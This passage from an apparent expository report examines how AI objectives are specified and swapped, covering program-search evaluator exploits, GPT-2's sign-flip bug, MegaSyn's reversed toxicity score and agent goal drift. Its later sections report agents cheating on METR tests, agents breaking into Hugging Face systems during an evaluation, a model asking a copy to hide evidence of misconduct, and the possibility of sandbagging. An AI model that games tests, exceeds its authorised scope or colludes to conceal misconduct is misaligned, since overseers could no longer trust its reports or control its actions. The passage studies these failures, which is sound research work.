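| One example program per prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (always the original prompt) | 0 of 5 |
| A different language model, StarCoder | 0 of 5 |

With only five runs each, the difference between two successes and none could be luck. The sizes of the partial collections are more informative, and they fell most when the researchers removed the skeleton or evolution. StarCoder still found collections large enough to improve on an earlier mathematical record. Random mutations did much worse than either language model. Even after 50 million programs, their best result was about 240 vectors short of the target, although the researchers had used FunSearch's best solutions to guide the tuning of the mutations.

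AlphaEvolve also did worse on matrix multiplication when its developers removed evolution, the larger language model or the problem-specific context in the prompt. People rewrite that context for each problem, so it matters as well as the parts that stay fixed. However, a stronger language model isn't always worth the cost. On one easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but could beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder problem about points in a finite plane, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

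Several groups have built open versions of these systems, so outsiders can examine how the search works. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), reports results at least as good as AlphaEvolve's published ones on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, it beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four open systems on 16 tasks. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits were more likely to raise the score if they changed the program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in an external library. About 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Most of the computing budget went on branches that contributed nothing to the final program. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work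 by Gideoni and others in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary ones. The language model may therefore contribute more to the results than the evolutionary method does on some tasks.

A language model also brings biases that don't come from the scoring function. In three runs on a related problem, FunSearch found a complete collection of vectors. All three collections were symmetric, although fewer than 1 per cent of the possible ones are. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's training on human code and partly to the preference for short programs. Such biases help when good solutions are regular, but they could slow the search when only irregular solutions score well. This may be why evolving programs that search for solutions works better on problems without much symmetry.

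### Scores that a search can climb

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when the evaluator is efficient and its score shows how much better one solution is than another. The evaluator has to be automatic because a run may test millions of programs. It should also use limited computing, though the limit depends on the system. FunSearch needs each test to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test one candidate, divided among many machines. Neither system is practical if a person has to do a laboratory experiment for each test.

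A yes-or-no score can't guide the search toward a correct answer, because all wrong answers get the same score. With such a score, the search has to try rows blindly in the 40-bit version of the bit-flipping task. If the score instead counts the correct bits, the search can flip each bit once, keep the flips that raise the count, and finish within 40 trials.

People can often turn a yes-or-no question into a graded one. In the sphere problem, the centres of two neighbouring spheres must be at least 2 units apart. Georgiev and colleagues gave each overlapping pair a penalty of 2 − d, where d is the distance between the centres, and added up the penalties. Moving two centres from 1.90 to 1.95 apart halves their penalty from 0.10 to 0.05, although the arrangement is still invalid. For matrix multiplication, the number of multiplications is a whole number that seldom changes, so AlphaEvolve's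 evaluator also measured how many random starts reached the lowest number. A program could then improve its score by reaching the same number from more starts.

Unfinished mathematical proofs are hard to grade. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but an attempt missing one step may be no closer to success than an attempt missing ten. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore put proof generation outside FunSearch's scope. A yes-or-no test is still useful alongside a graded score. When AlphaEvolve speeds up existing code, for example, the evaluator can reject programs that give wrong answers and rank the rest by speed.

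The choice of test inputs is part of the objective too. In one geometry problem, the aim is to slide n thin triangles along a line so that together they cover as little area as possible. When the score measured the area for a fixed n, AlphaEvolve beat a known construction within 5 to 10 rounds. The researchers then asked for a single readable program that worked for every n, and averaged its score over small and large values of n. AlphaEvolve's first programs did worse than the known construction for large n, and it produced competitive ones only after the researchers suggested that construction as a starting point.

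### When the search exploits the score

An evaluator is a program and can contain mistakes. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve had to propose a mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated certain areas under curves numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the estimation method and got impossibly high scores.

For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A function that equals 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else gets an estimated area of 1, although its true area is 0. If the objective is a large area, a search can score well with this function because it maximizes the estimate rather than the true area.

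Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which leaves no room for spikes between the sampled points. They didn't test this on the original problem, but the same restriction worked on several similar ones. Other loopholes appeared when an evaluator checked a condition such as "never negative" only at selected points, or relied on a cheap language model that made mistakes. Terence Tao, a co-author, describes AlphaEvolve in his 2025 blog post *math discovery at scale* as extremely good at finding such "exploits", for example by using degenerate solutions.

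These cases are good evidence that the search follows the written score and not the intention behind it. Describing the intended problem in the prompt can affect which programs the language model proposes, but only the score determines how they rank. The search would build on a program that satisfied a mistaken score just as it would on a genuine discovery. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are normally not allowed to change the evaluator's code, so these exploits differ from an agent tampering with its scorer, which a later section covers.

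The best repairs rule out the flawed solution or give it no credit. For matrix multiplication, the evaluator rounds every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so a method that is only approximately right gets no credit. In the sphere problem, the total penalty might never reach exactly zero because of the computer's limited precision. The researchers accepted arrangements with a tiny remaining penalty only because they could then prove that an exact solution existed nearby. In the triangle problem, they checked the calculated areas with a second method.

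Engineers can also limit what the evolved code controls. Google's scheduling rule only ranks the machines left after another program has removed those that can't run the job, so even a bad rule can't assign a job to a machine without enough memory.

A correct evaluator can still mislead the search if it tests too few cases, so developers often keep some cases out of the search. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs for competitive programming problems on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems, meaning that their gains on the public tests didn't carry over to the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

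## What happened when the sign of an objective was flipped?

Putting a minus sign in front of a score turns a search for the best solution into a search for the worst. The planner that escaped a chasing dot worked this way, with its distance cost reversed. Two better-known systems also had their scores reversed. A version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model learned to write fluent text of the kind its raters had been told to score very low, and a drug-design program proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be toxic. In both cases, a score meant for avoiding something bad was good enough to guide a system towards it, although the evidence for the molecules is mostly predictions.

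### A reward learned from people, with a penalty for drift

GPT-2 learned to write by predicting text from millions of web pages. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained it further to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Raters picked the best of four possible continuations of each passage. A second network, called a reward model, learned from about 5,000 of these choices to score any continuation with a number r, and reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to write continuations with a high r. When the training worked as intended, raters preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88 per cent of the time.

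Maximising r alone goes wrong because a reward model is reliable only for text like its training text. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 to get the most positive score it could from an automatic sentiment classifier, with nothing to keep its language normal. It answered every passage with strings such as "easily easily easily", and its average score corresponded to a 99.97 per cent probability that the text was positive.

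The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation, and β sets the size of the penalty. The probability of the continuation is ρ under the original model and π under the model in training. If training has made a continuation 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. The average of the logarithm over everything the new model writes is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from normal text. The penalty also helped define the objective on this task, since the raters judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

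With this reward, the best possible model multiplies each continuation's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward:

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

So a continuation needs both a good reward and a reasonable chance of appearing in ordinary text.

### The bug

During the project, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The model was therefore trained toward negative sentiment but still wrote natural language. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent.

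An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are four kinds of continuation, β is 0.5, and the original model writes gibberish one time in a billion. The last two columns were calculated with the formula for the best possible model, first using r and then −r. All columns except the reward are percentages.

| Continuation | Original model | Reward r | Trained on r | Trained on −r |
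|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 30 | 1 | 76 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 69 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Sexually explicit | 1 | −4 | under 0.001 | 98 |
| Gibberish | under 0.001 | −4 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Explicit text and gibberish have the same reward, so the reversed reward favours them equally. But the original model sometimes writes explicit text and almost never writes gibberish, and the penalty preserves that difference.

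This could only have happened if the penalty still discouraged drift, which seems inconsistent with the statement that its sign flipped. If the bug had negated the whole formula, the model would have maximised −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards drift. In the example, a model that always wrote gibberish would then score 14.4, and one that always wrote explicit text would score only 6.3. The reported behaviour fits −r − β log(π/ρ), where only the sign of the first term has changed.

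Ziegler and colleagues don't show the faulty code or say exactly which terms changed sign, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account in almost the same words. In the 2024 video script *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the pseudonymous Writer guesses that the code used one reversed quantity in two places, so the penalty would have flipped twice and kept its correct sign. That would explain the researchers' wording, but Writer presents it only as plausible.

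The researchers were asleep while the model trained, and they noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop a production line, could have let a rater halt the run. This implies that raters were reading the output during training. If the reward model was also learning from their latest judgements, as it did in some of the project's experiments, each low rating for explicit text would have made the reversed reward better at steering the model towards such text.

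An automatic check might not have caught the mistake either. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, on current methods for training on human feedback, advises watching the KL divergence because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. But here the penalty still kept the model close to ordinary text, so the value may have looked normal.

OpenAI called the result "maximally bad output", which is roughly right by the standard of the raters' instructions. One contributor to a forum discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, objects that text can be much worse. The only measure of bad text in training was a reward model built from judgements of short continuations, and the raters' instructions singled out sexual and offensive content. Ziegler and colleagues describe the incident in one paragraph, without samples or scores, so nobody else can check how fluent the text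 was or how consistently the model produced it.

This was a build-time swap, because GPT-2 acquired its new behaviour by training on the reversed reward. Its ability to write English carried over from earlier training on web text, and the penalty protected it. Another contributor to the same discussion reports making sign errors many times, and says the system usually failed to learn at all. That contributor thinks the danger would be greater in a system that was already very capable before it received its goal as a separate piece of code, but doubts that anyone will build advanced AI that way. GPT-2 falls between the two cases, because it could already write when the faulty training began but still had to learn what to write.

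### A drug-design program that looked for toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses a program called MegaSyn to propose molecules for new drugs. Trained models predict the properties of each candidate, and those predictions guide the search. MegaSyn normally penalizes predicted toxicity. When the company's researchers were invited to speak about misuse at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, they prepared for the talk by making MegaSyn reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the threshold they had chosen.

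Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the output contained known chemical weapons and many new molecules. Fabio Urbina, who worked on the experiment, told the magazine that the work was no different from what the company usually does with such programs. He and his colleague Sean Ekins were uneasy about the results and took no further steps to narrow them down or test them.

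The 40,000 molecules are good evidence that the search worked under the new score, but much weaker evidence of toxicity, because the model that predicted the toxicity also guided the search. Nobody made any of the molecules, and the researchers didn't assess whether anyone could. The output included known weapons, which confirms that some predictions were right, but the researchers don't say how many of the 40,000 were known weapons. Many of the other designs were very different from the molecules the toxicity model was trained on, so its predictions for them are uncertain. Some could be less toxic than predicted, and others might be impossible to make or might fall apart quickly.

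Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes have repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be in practice. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* lists some of the obstacles, including unstable compounds, raw materials, manufacturing capacity and regulation, and says they partly explain why software of this kind hasn't produced miracle drugs either. A long list of high-scoring molecules is only an early step in drug discovery too, so the experiment compares MegaSyn's two objectives at a stage where neither has been tested much. Elana Fertig, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, still thought that such quick results could speed up weapons development.

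MegaSyn is harder to classify than GPT-2. The researchers changed the scoring rule, but the models that predict toxicity did the same job as before. If the molecule generator also kept its weights, this was a run-time swap, like giving an evolutionary search a new evaluator. But such generators can also learn from the scores their molecules receive, and if this one did, the new objective would have changed its weights. The researchers mention training the generator but don't make clear whether they trained it specifically for this experiment or whether it kept learning during the search. They withheld the details of their approach, so outsiders can't determine whether the weights changed.

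### When is a reversed score still informative?

A model that predicts toxicity well enough to keep chemists away from dangerous molecules has to rank molecules by danger, so it can also be used to find the most dangerous ones. Similarly, GPT-2's reward model could discourage explicit text only because it could detect such text, which meant it could also encourage it. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on Arbital, an online reference site about AI alignment, describes the general worry. If a machine contains an exact description V of everything people value, flipping the sign of V would be enough to make the machine pursue whatever people would hate most.

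The page's remedy is to leave out the information that distinguishes death from fates worse than death. A system could give them all the same label and avoid them equally. If its objective were then reversed, it might still do something terrible, but it could not identify the worst outcome.

Leaving information out of the reward model limits the damage from a flipped sign, but it also makes training on the correct reward less effective. In the GPT-2 example, if the reward model never gave less than −1, explicit text would score −1 instead of −4. Training on the reversed reward would then raise the share of explicit text from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, instead of 98 per cent. But after training on the correct reward, explicit text would still turn up about once in 2,150 continuations, compared with once in about 870,000 when the reward model could score it at −4. According to a comment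 below the Arbital page, leaving information out is also difficult because learning what people value means comparing it with what they don't, so knowledge of one tends to bring knowledge of the other.

Some scores lose most of their information when their sign is flipped, even if nobody designed them to. Reversing a yes-or-no safety check on bridge designs would reward every unsafe design equally, so a heap of girders would score as well as a bridge with one weak joint. Numerical scores can also be less informative in reverse. When researchers had ten leading open reward models score every possible one-word answer to a question about values, the scores separated the better answers more finely than the worse ones. A search using one of those models in reverse would therefore get less precise guidance than one using it normally.

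A search can also exploit errors in its score, whether it is maximizing or minimizing that score, just as planners exploit errors in a learned world model. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (2025) gives an example from drug design. Programs that estimate how well a molecule fits a protein count the points of contact between them, so a generator can raise the estimate by adding long, floppy chains. The chains make the molecule harder to produce and worse at getting into cells.

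*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) compared searches for cancer drugs with and without a safeguard against reward hacking. Three trained models predicted how strongly a molecule would block a certain protein, how stable it would be in the body and how easily it would enter cells. Without the safeguard, the search found molecules that had good predictions but bore little resemblance to the training data or to known drugs of that type. With the safeguard, a molecule scored zero unless it was similar enough to molecules in each model's training data. The predictions still improved, and the designs shared a characteristic structure with known drugs and included an already approved drug.

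There is less reason to trust a prediction about a molecule that doesn't resemble known drugs, although such a molecule may be excellent, and resemblance doesn't prove that a design works. The safeguard works much like the penalty for GPT-2, which was partly meant to keep the model's text within the range that the reward model could score reliably. The safeguard also limits how new a design can be. Yoshizawa and colleagues found that requiring high similarity to three separate sets of training data might leave no molecule that met all three requirements, so their program had to search for workable similarity limits as well as for drugs.

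## Will a prompted language-model agent pursue any task it is assigned?

A language-model agent can take on a wider range of tasks than the other systems covered so far, and needs only a new instruction to switch between them. The best agents now finish some software jobs that would take a skilled person more than a working day, and one has learned to win unfamiliar games without being told their aim. But an instruction doesn't override everything the model learned in training. An agent may refuse a task or drift away from it during a long run, and some agents find ways to score well without doing the work.

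### A fixed model in a loop

An agent consists of a language model, whose weights stay the same, and an ordinary program called a scaffold or harness, which connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The user describes the task in words. The scaffold then repeats four steps:

1. It gives the model the text so far, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the task, a list of tools and a record of earlier steps.
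2. The model writes a continuation, usually some reasoning followed by a command for one of the tools.
3. The scaffold runs the command.
4. It adds the result to the record and goes back to step 1, unless the model has given a final answer or the budget has run out.

Suppose the task is "find out why the website is slow and fix it". The model might first request the server's log, which shows that one database query takes nine seconds. It then rewrites the query, measures the loading time again and reports the improvement. If the next task is to translate a contract, only the text in step 1 changes, so changing the task is a run-time swap.

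Like an instructed robot, the agent is a conditioned policy, but its input can describe almost any objective. A classical planner keeps the goal in a separate file and tests every plan against it, whereas the agent has no separate slot for the goal and usually no such test. The model must infer the objective from text that also contains logs, web pages and its own earlier notes, and its training determines how it interprets all of them. "Make all the tests pass" could mean repairing the program or deleting the tests that fail. The task also becomes a smaller part of the text as the record grows. A 100-word task is half of a 200-word record but only 0.1 per cent of a 100,000-word one.

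### How long a task can an agent finish?

The organisation METR, which tests advanced AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled people to do most of them and recorded how long they took. Each agent then gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

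p = 1 / (1 + e^(β log₂(t/h)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50 per cent time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.6, about the average on METR's tasks, an agent with a 2-hour horizon succeeds at 65 per cent of 1-hour tasks, 35 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 14 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

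*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people. It also averages over very different results. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlike most jobs, the tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

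These figures show that one set of weights can pursue many objectives, but they compare agents with people, not with systems built for each task. They also cover a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or a web browser.

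Awkward tools may explain part of the gap. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in 75 per cent of the failures that its developers examined. But agents did about as badly on another benchmark that gave them the underlying text of web pages. METR warns that the estimates are noisy, because many benchmarks have only an overall published score and no measured human times. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have changed.

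Benchmark tasks also take little effort to run and score, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning to train agents to do better on them. An agent's wide range of skills may therefore come as much from the variety of its training tasks as from a general ability to take on new ones.

### Games that come without an aim

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games for testing agents on tasks they haven't seen before. An agent sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Its prompt includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," but not what winning involves, so the agent has to find out by experiment. Each game has several levels that build on the earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept a game only if at least two of ten untrained people could finish it.

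The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human baseline:

level score = min(1.15, human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent for the level, and one that uses ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so finishing only the first level of a five-level game earns at most 6.7 per cent of the total score.

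At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. It must have failed most of the levels, because inefficiency alone can't explain such a low score. The testers stop an agent that uses more than five times the human number of actions, and an agent that finished every level just within that limit would still score about 4 per cent.

By September, the best score had risen to 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used its Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The launch setup was similar in that it carried each reply over to the next turn. ARC Prize described that setup at the time as having no harness, so the conditions may not have been identical, but a small difference in setup is unlikely to explain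 such a large rise.

The scaffold still matters a great deal. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. At a low reasoning setting, it scored 17.5 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the second one. Much of the model's apparent inability to play must therefore have been difficulty keeping track of what it had already worked out.

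In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to find routes, plan fights and predict the patrols' movements, and checked its predictions against what it saw. The agent had in effect built a world model and a planner for an objective it had just discovered.

This is strong evidence that an agent can work out an unstated aim and pursue it efficiently. However, ARC Prize notes that the games, unlike many real tasks, are predictable and have fixed, closed-ended goals. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a developer trained a model on similar games, which *ARC-AGI-3* lists as a risk. Winning a harmless puzzle doesn't conflict with anything a model's training is likely to favour, so the games can't show whether an agent would pursue an aim that does.

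### The same skill under different rules

A tester can find out how far a skill depends on its usual objective by keeping the task almost the same and changing the rule for a correct answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks, including adding two-digit numbers in unusual bases. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63 instead of the usual 62, because the right-hand column adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three ones.

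A model could fail this test because it didn't understand the instruction, so the researchers added a simpler comprehension check. For arithmetic, they asked the model for the number after a given one. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in per cent, when the prompt told it to think step by step. The third column gives its accuracy after it had also seen 16 worked examples.

| Base | No examples | 16 examples | Comprehension check |
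|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100 |

GPT-4 usually understood what base 9 meant but couldn't add reliably in it. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ordinary arithmetic, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than similarity. Examples in the prompt helped a lot without changing any weights, though some of the gap remained. Because the examples also showed GPT-4 how to do the sums, the improvement doesn't prove that it already had the full skill.

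Most of these changes affect the conditions of the task more than its objective. The change closest to a new winning condition was in the card game SET, where a player looks for three cards that fit together. Normally the numbers on the cards must be all the same or all different, but under the altered rule exactly two had to match. GPT-4 did worse under this rule too.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) attributes such results to how language models are trained. They learn mainly by predicting the next word of existing text, so they should do better at tasks that are common in that text than at rare ones that need the same steps. For example, people online often disguise text by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet but seldom by moving it 2 places, so models should be better at the 13-place shift. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found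 that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on many of these tasks but still showed the same general pattern.

GPT-4 and o1 are now old, and the results for newer reasoning models are mixed. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models, both trained with reinforcement learning, on problems whose premises contradicted well-known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model. Because both models are small, these drops are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

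*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) used computer programs to separate two kinds of "what if" question. Suppose a program adds a secret number to its input, and a model is asked what the output would be if the input were 4. If the question states that the secret number is 5, the model only has to apply the new input. If the question states only that an input of 3 gave 8, the model must first work out the secret number. In code, reasoning models such as o4-mini were almost perfect when they only had to apply a stated change, but scored under half when they had to infer something first.

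*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) compares models on 35 games, including ordinary checkers and a version with different goals. By one measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on both, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.25 and 0.30. But the scores appear to reflect how accurately a model applies a game's rules, not how well it plays. A new goal needn't change the effect of any move, so similar scores on the two versions are unsurprising.

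Reversed aims have had even less testing. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) includes noughts and crosses with the rule that three in a row loses, but the models only have to name the winner of a finished game. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a reversed convention rather than a reversed aim. It placed objects correctly on a map 98 per cent of the time with the usual compass directions, but only 9 per cent of the time when the researchers rotated them by 180 degrees, although it passed every comprehension check.

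Nobody seems to have published a sound test of whether a current agent can play a familiar game to lose. Such a test would need an opponent that is also trying to lose and, for comparison, a program built to play the game with its objective reversed.

### What a new prompt leaves in place

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons, and may also use separate filters to block them. A user can't turn off these restrictions just by writing a different task, although people sometimes find wordings that get around them. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

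Models may also favour some outcomes before anyone gives them a task. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking more closely. This suggests that training produces fairly consistent preferences. The finding is weaker evidence about how models carry out assigned tasks, because choosing between outcomes in answer to a question is different from acting to bring one about.

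In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested agents' behaviour more directly in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent then traded shares while receiving messages that favoured a competing goal, including reports that rival funds were making more money and emails from unhappy stakeholders. None of the messages directly told it to change its goal.

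The researchers measured drift by comparing the agent's purchases under pressure with those it made without pressure. If it normally spent 80 per cent of its budget on shares that suited its goal, but only 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. They tested four models from 2024. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. The difference may mean that the models already leaned towards lower emissions, though the messages in favour of emissions cuts may also have been more persuasive.

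Drift fell significantly when the prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed almost entirely on task for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting. Some of the drift under the plainer prompt may have reflected a reasonable reading of the situation, since a human fund manager would also pay attention to the fund's stakeholders.

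The agents' drift in another version of the test is harder to excuse in this way. They had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then return to their original goal. They had clear instructions to sell the high-emission shares at that point, but drifted more after longer profit-making periods. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents increasingly continue the patterns in their own record as it grows. An agent that has bought oil shares many times may go on buying them because that is what usually comes next in the text. Newer models may handle this better, but these results don't cover them.

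### Cannot, will not, or pursues something else

If an agent is assigned to make a program run faster and the program ends up no faster, the agent may have tried and failed, refused, or altered the timer so that the program only appears to run faster. A benchmark that counts successes would record the first two cases identically and might count the third as a success.

The third problem has made it hard to measure the best agents. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how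 METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measure of the model's abilities. The difference between the first and last rows still shows that the agent often got a good score without doing the task as intended, though it doesn't show that the agent could have done those tasks honestly.

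Program searches also exploit mistakes in their evaluators, but their objective is the written score. These agents had an instruction in words, and some of their methods broke its rules. Reinforcement learning could produce this habit if it rewarded models for passing tests regardless of how they did so. METR's results don't establish the cause, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect the rate of cheating. In June 2025, METR had already described increasingly clear cases of models cheating to get impossibly high scores.

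The consequences can reach beyond a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August report concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had described the earlier GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model, with a much better understanding of what users intend. A model can understand an instruction without keeping to its limits. The agents in the July incident were plainly very skilled, but it is less clear whether they had dropped their assigned objective or were pursuing success in the evaluation too broadly.

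Testers can tell the three kinds of failure apart by changing one thing at a time. To check whether the agent lacks the ability, they can give it worked examples, better tools or more attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had designed by hand. On another game, it scored zero both with and without the harness. The model could therefore play the first game with help, although the people who designed the harness supplied some of the competence. Its failure on the second game even with the harness is better evidence that it lacked the ability, but different help might still have worked.

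Testers can check for a refusal by comparing the agent's performance on a forbidden task and a harmless one that needs the same skills, or by running a version of the model without the usual safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably for this purpose, but METR published no results comparing it with the standard version. If the agent may be pursuing something else, testers need to examine what it did as well as its score, then close any loophole it used and run the task again. An agent that took a shortcut but can do the work should then complete the task as intended.

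An agent could also sandbag, meaning do badly on purpose while appearing to try. Testers couldn't distinguish this from a lack of ability by the score alone, but they can look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, which METR had access to for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was reassured that OpenAI hadn't trained the model against its reasoning, which could have taught it to hide its intentions, and that the misbehaviour METR saw was fairly open.

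But METR worries that a future model with less visible misbehaviour may simply have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment, and OpenAI had reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR therefore argues that outside testers can't determine whether a model has learned to avoid detection using the usual pre-release tests, and would need deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

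## Why do trained policies fuse objectives with competence?

Training changes a policy only in ways that raise its score on the training objective, and nothing in that process favours keeping the objective separate from the skill. A network trained this way can play chess at grandmaster level without searching, and some game-playing networks compute something like a plan as they choose a move. But attempts to redirect trained policies have only partly worked, and only for aims close to those the policies already had. A policy may also have learned a different aim from the one its designers intended.

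### What amortisation leaves out

At every decision, a planner looks again for the action with the highest expected return under the current reward function. Training solves one much larger problem in advance, by looking for the weights θ that give the policy π_θ the highest expected return across the training situations:

θ* = the weights with the highest E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | π_θ]

Both problems depend on the reward, but the finished policy keeps only θ*, which doesn't record why any action was best.

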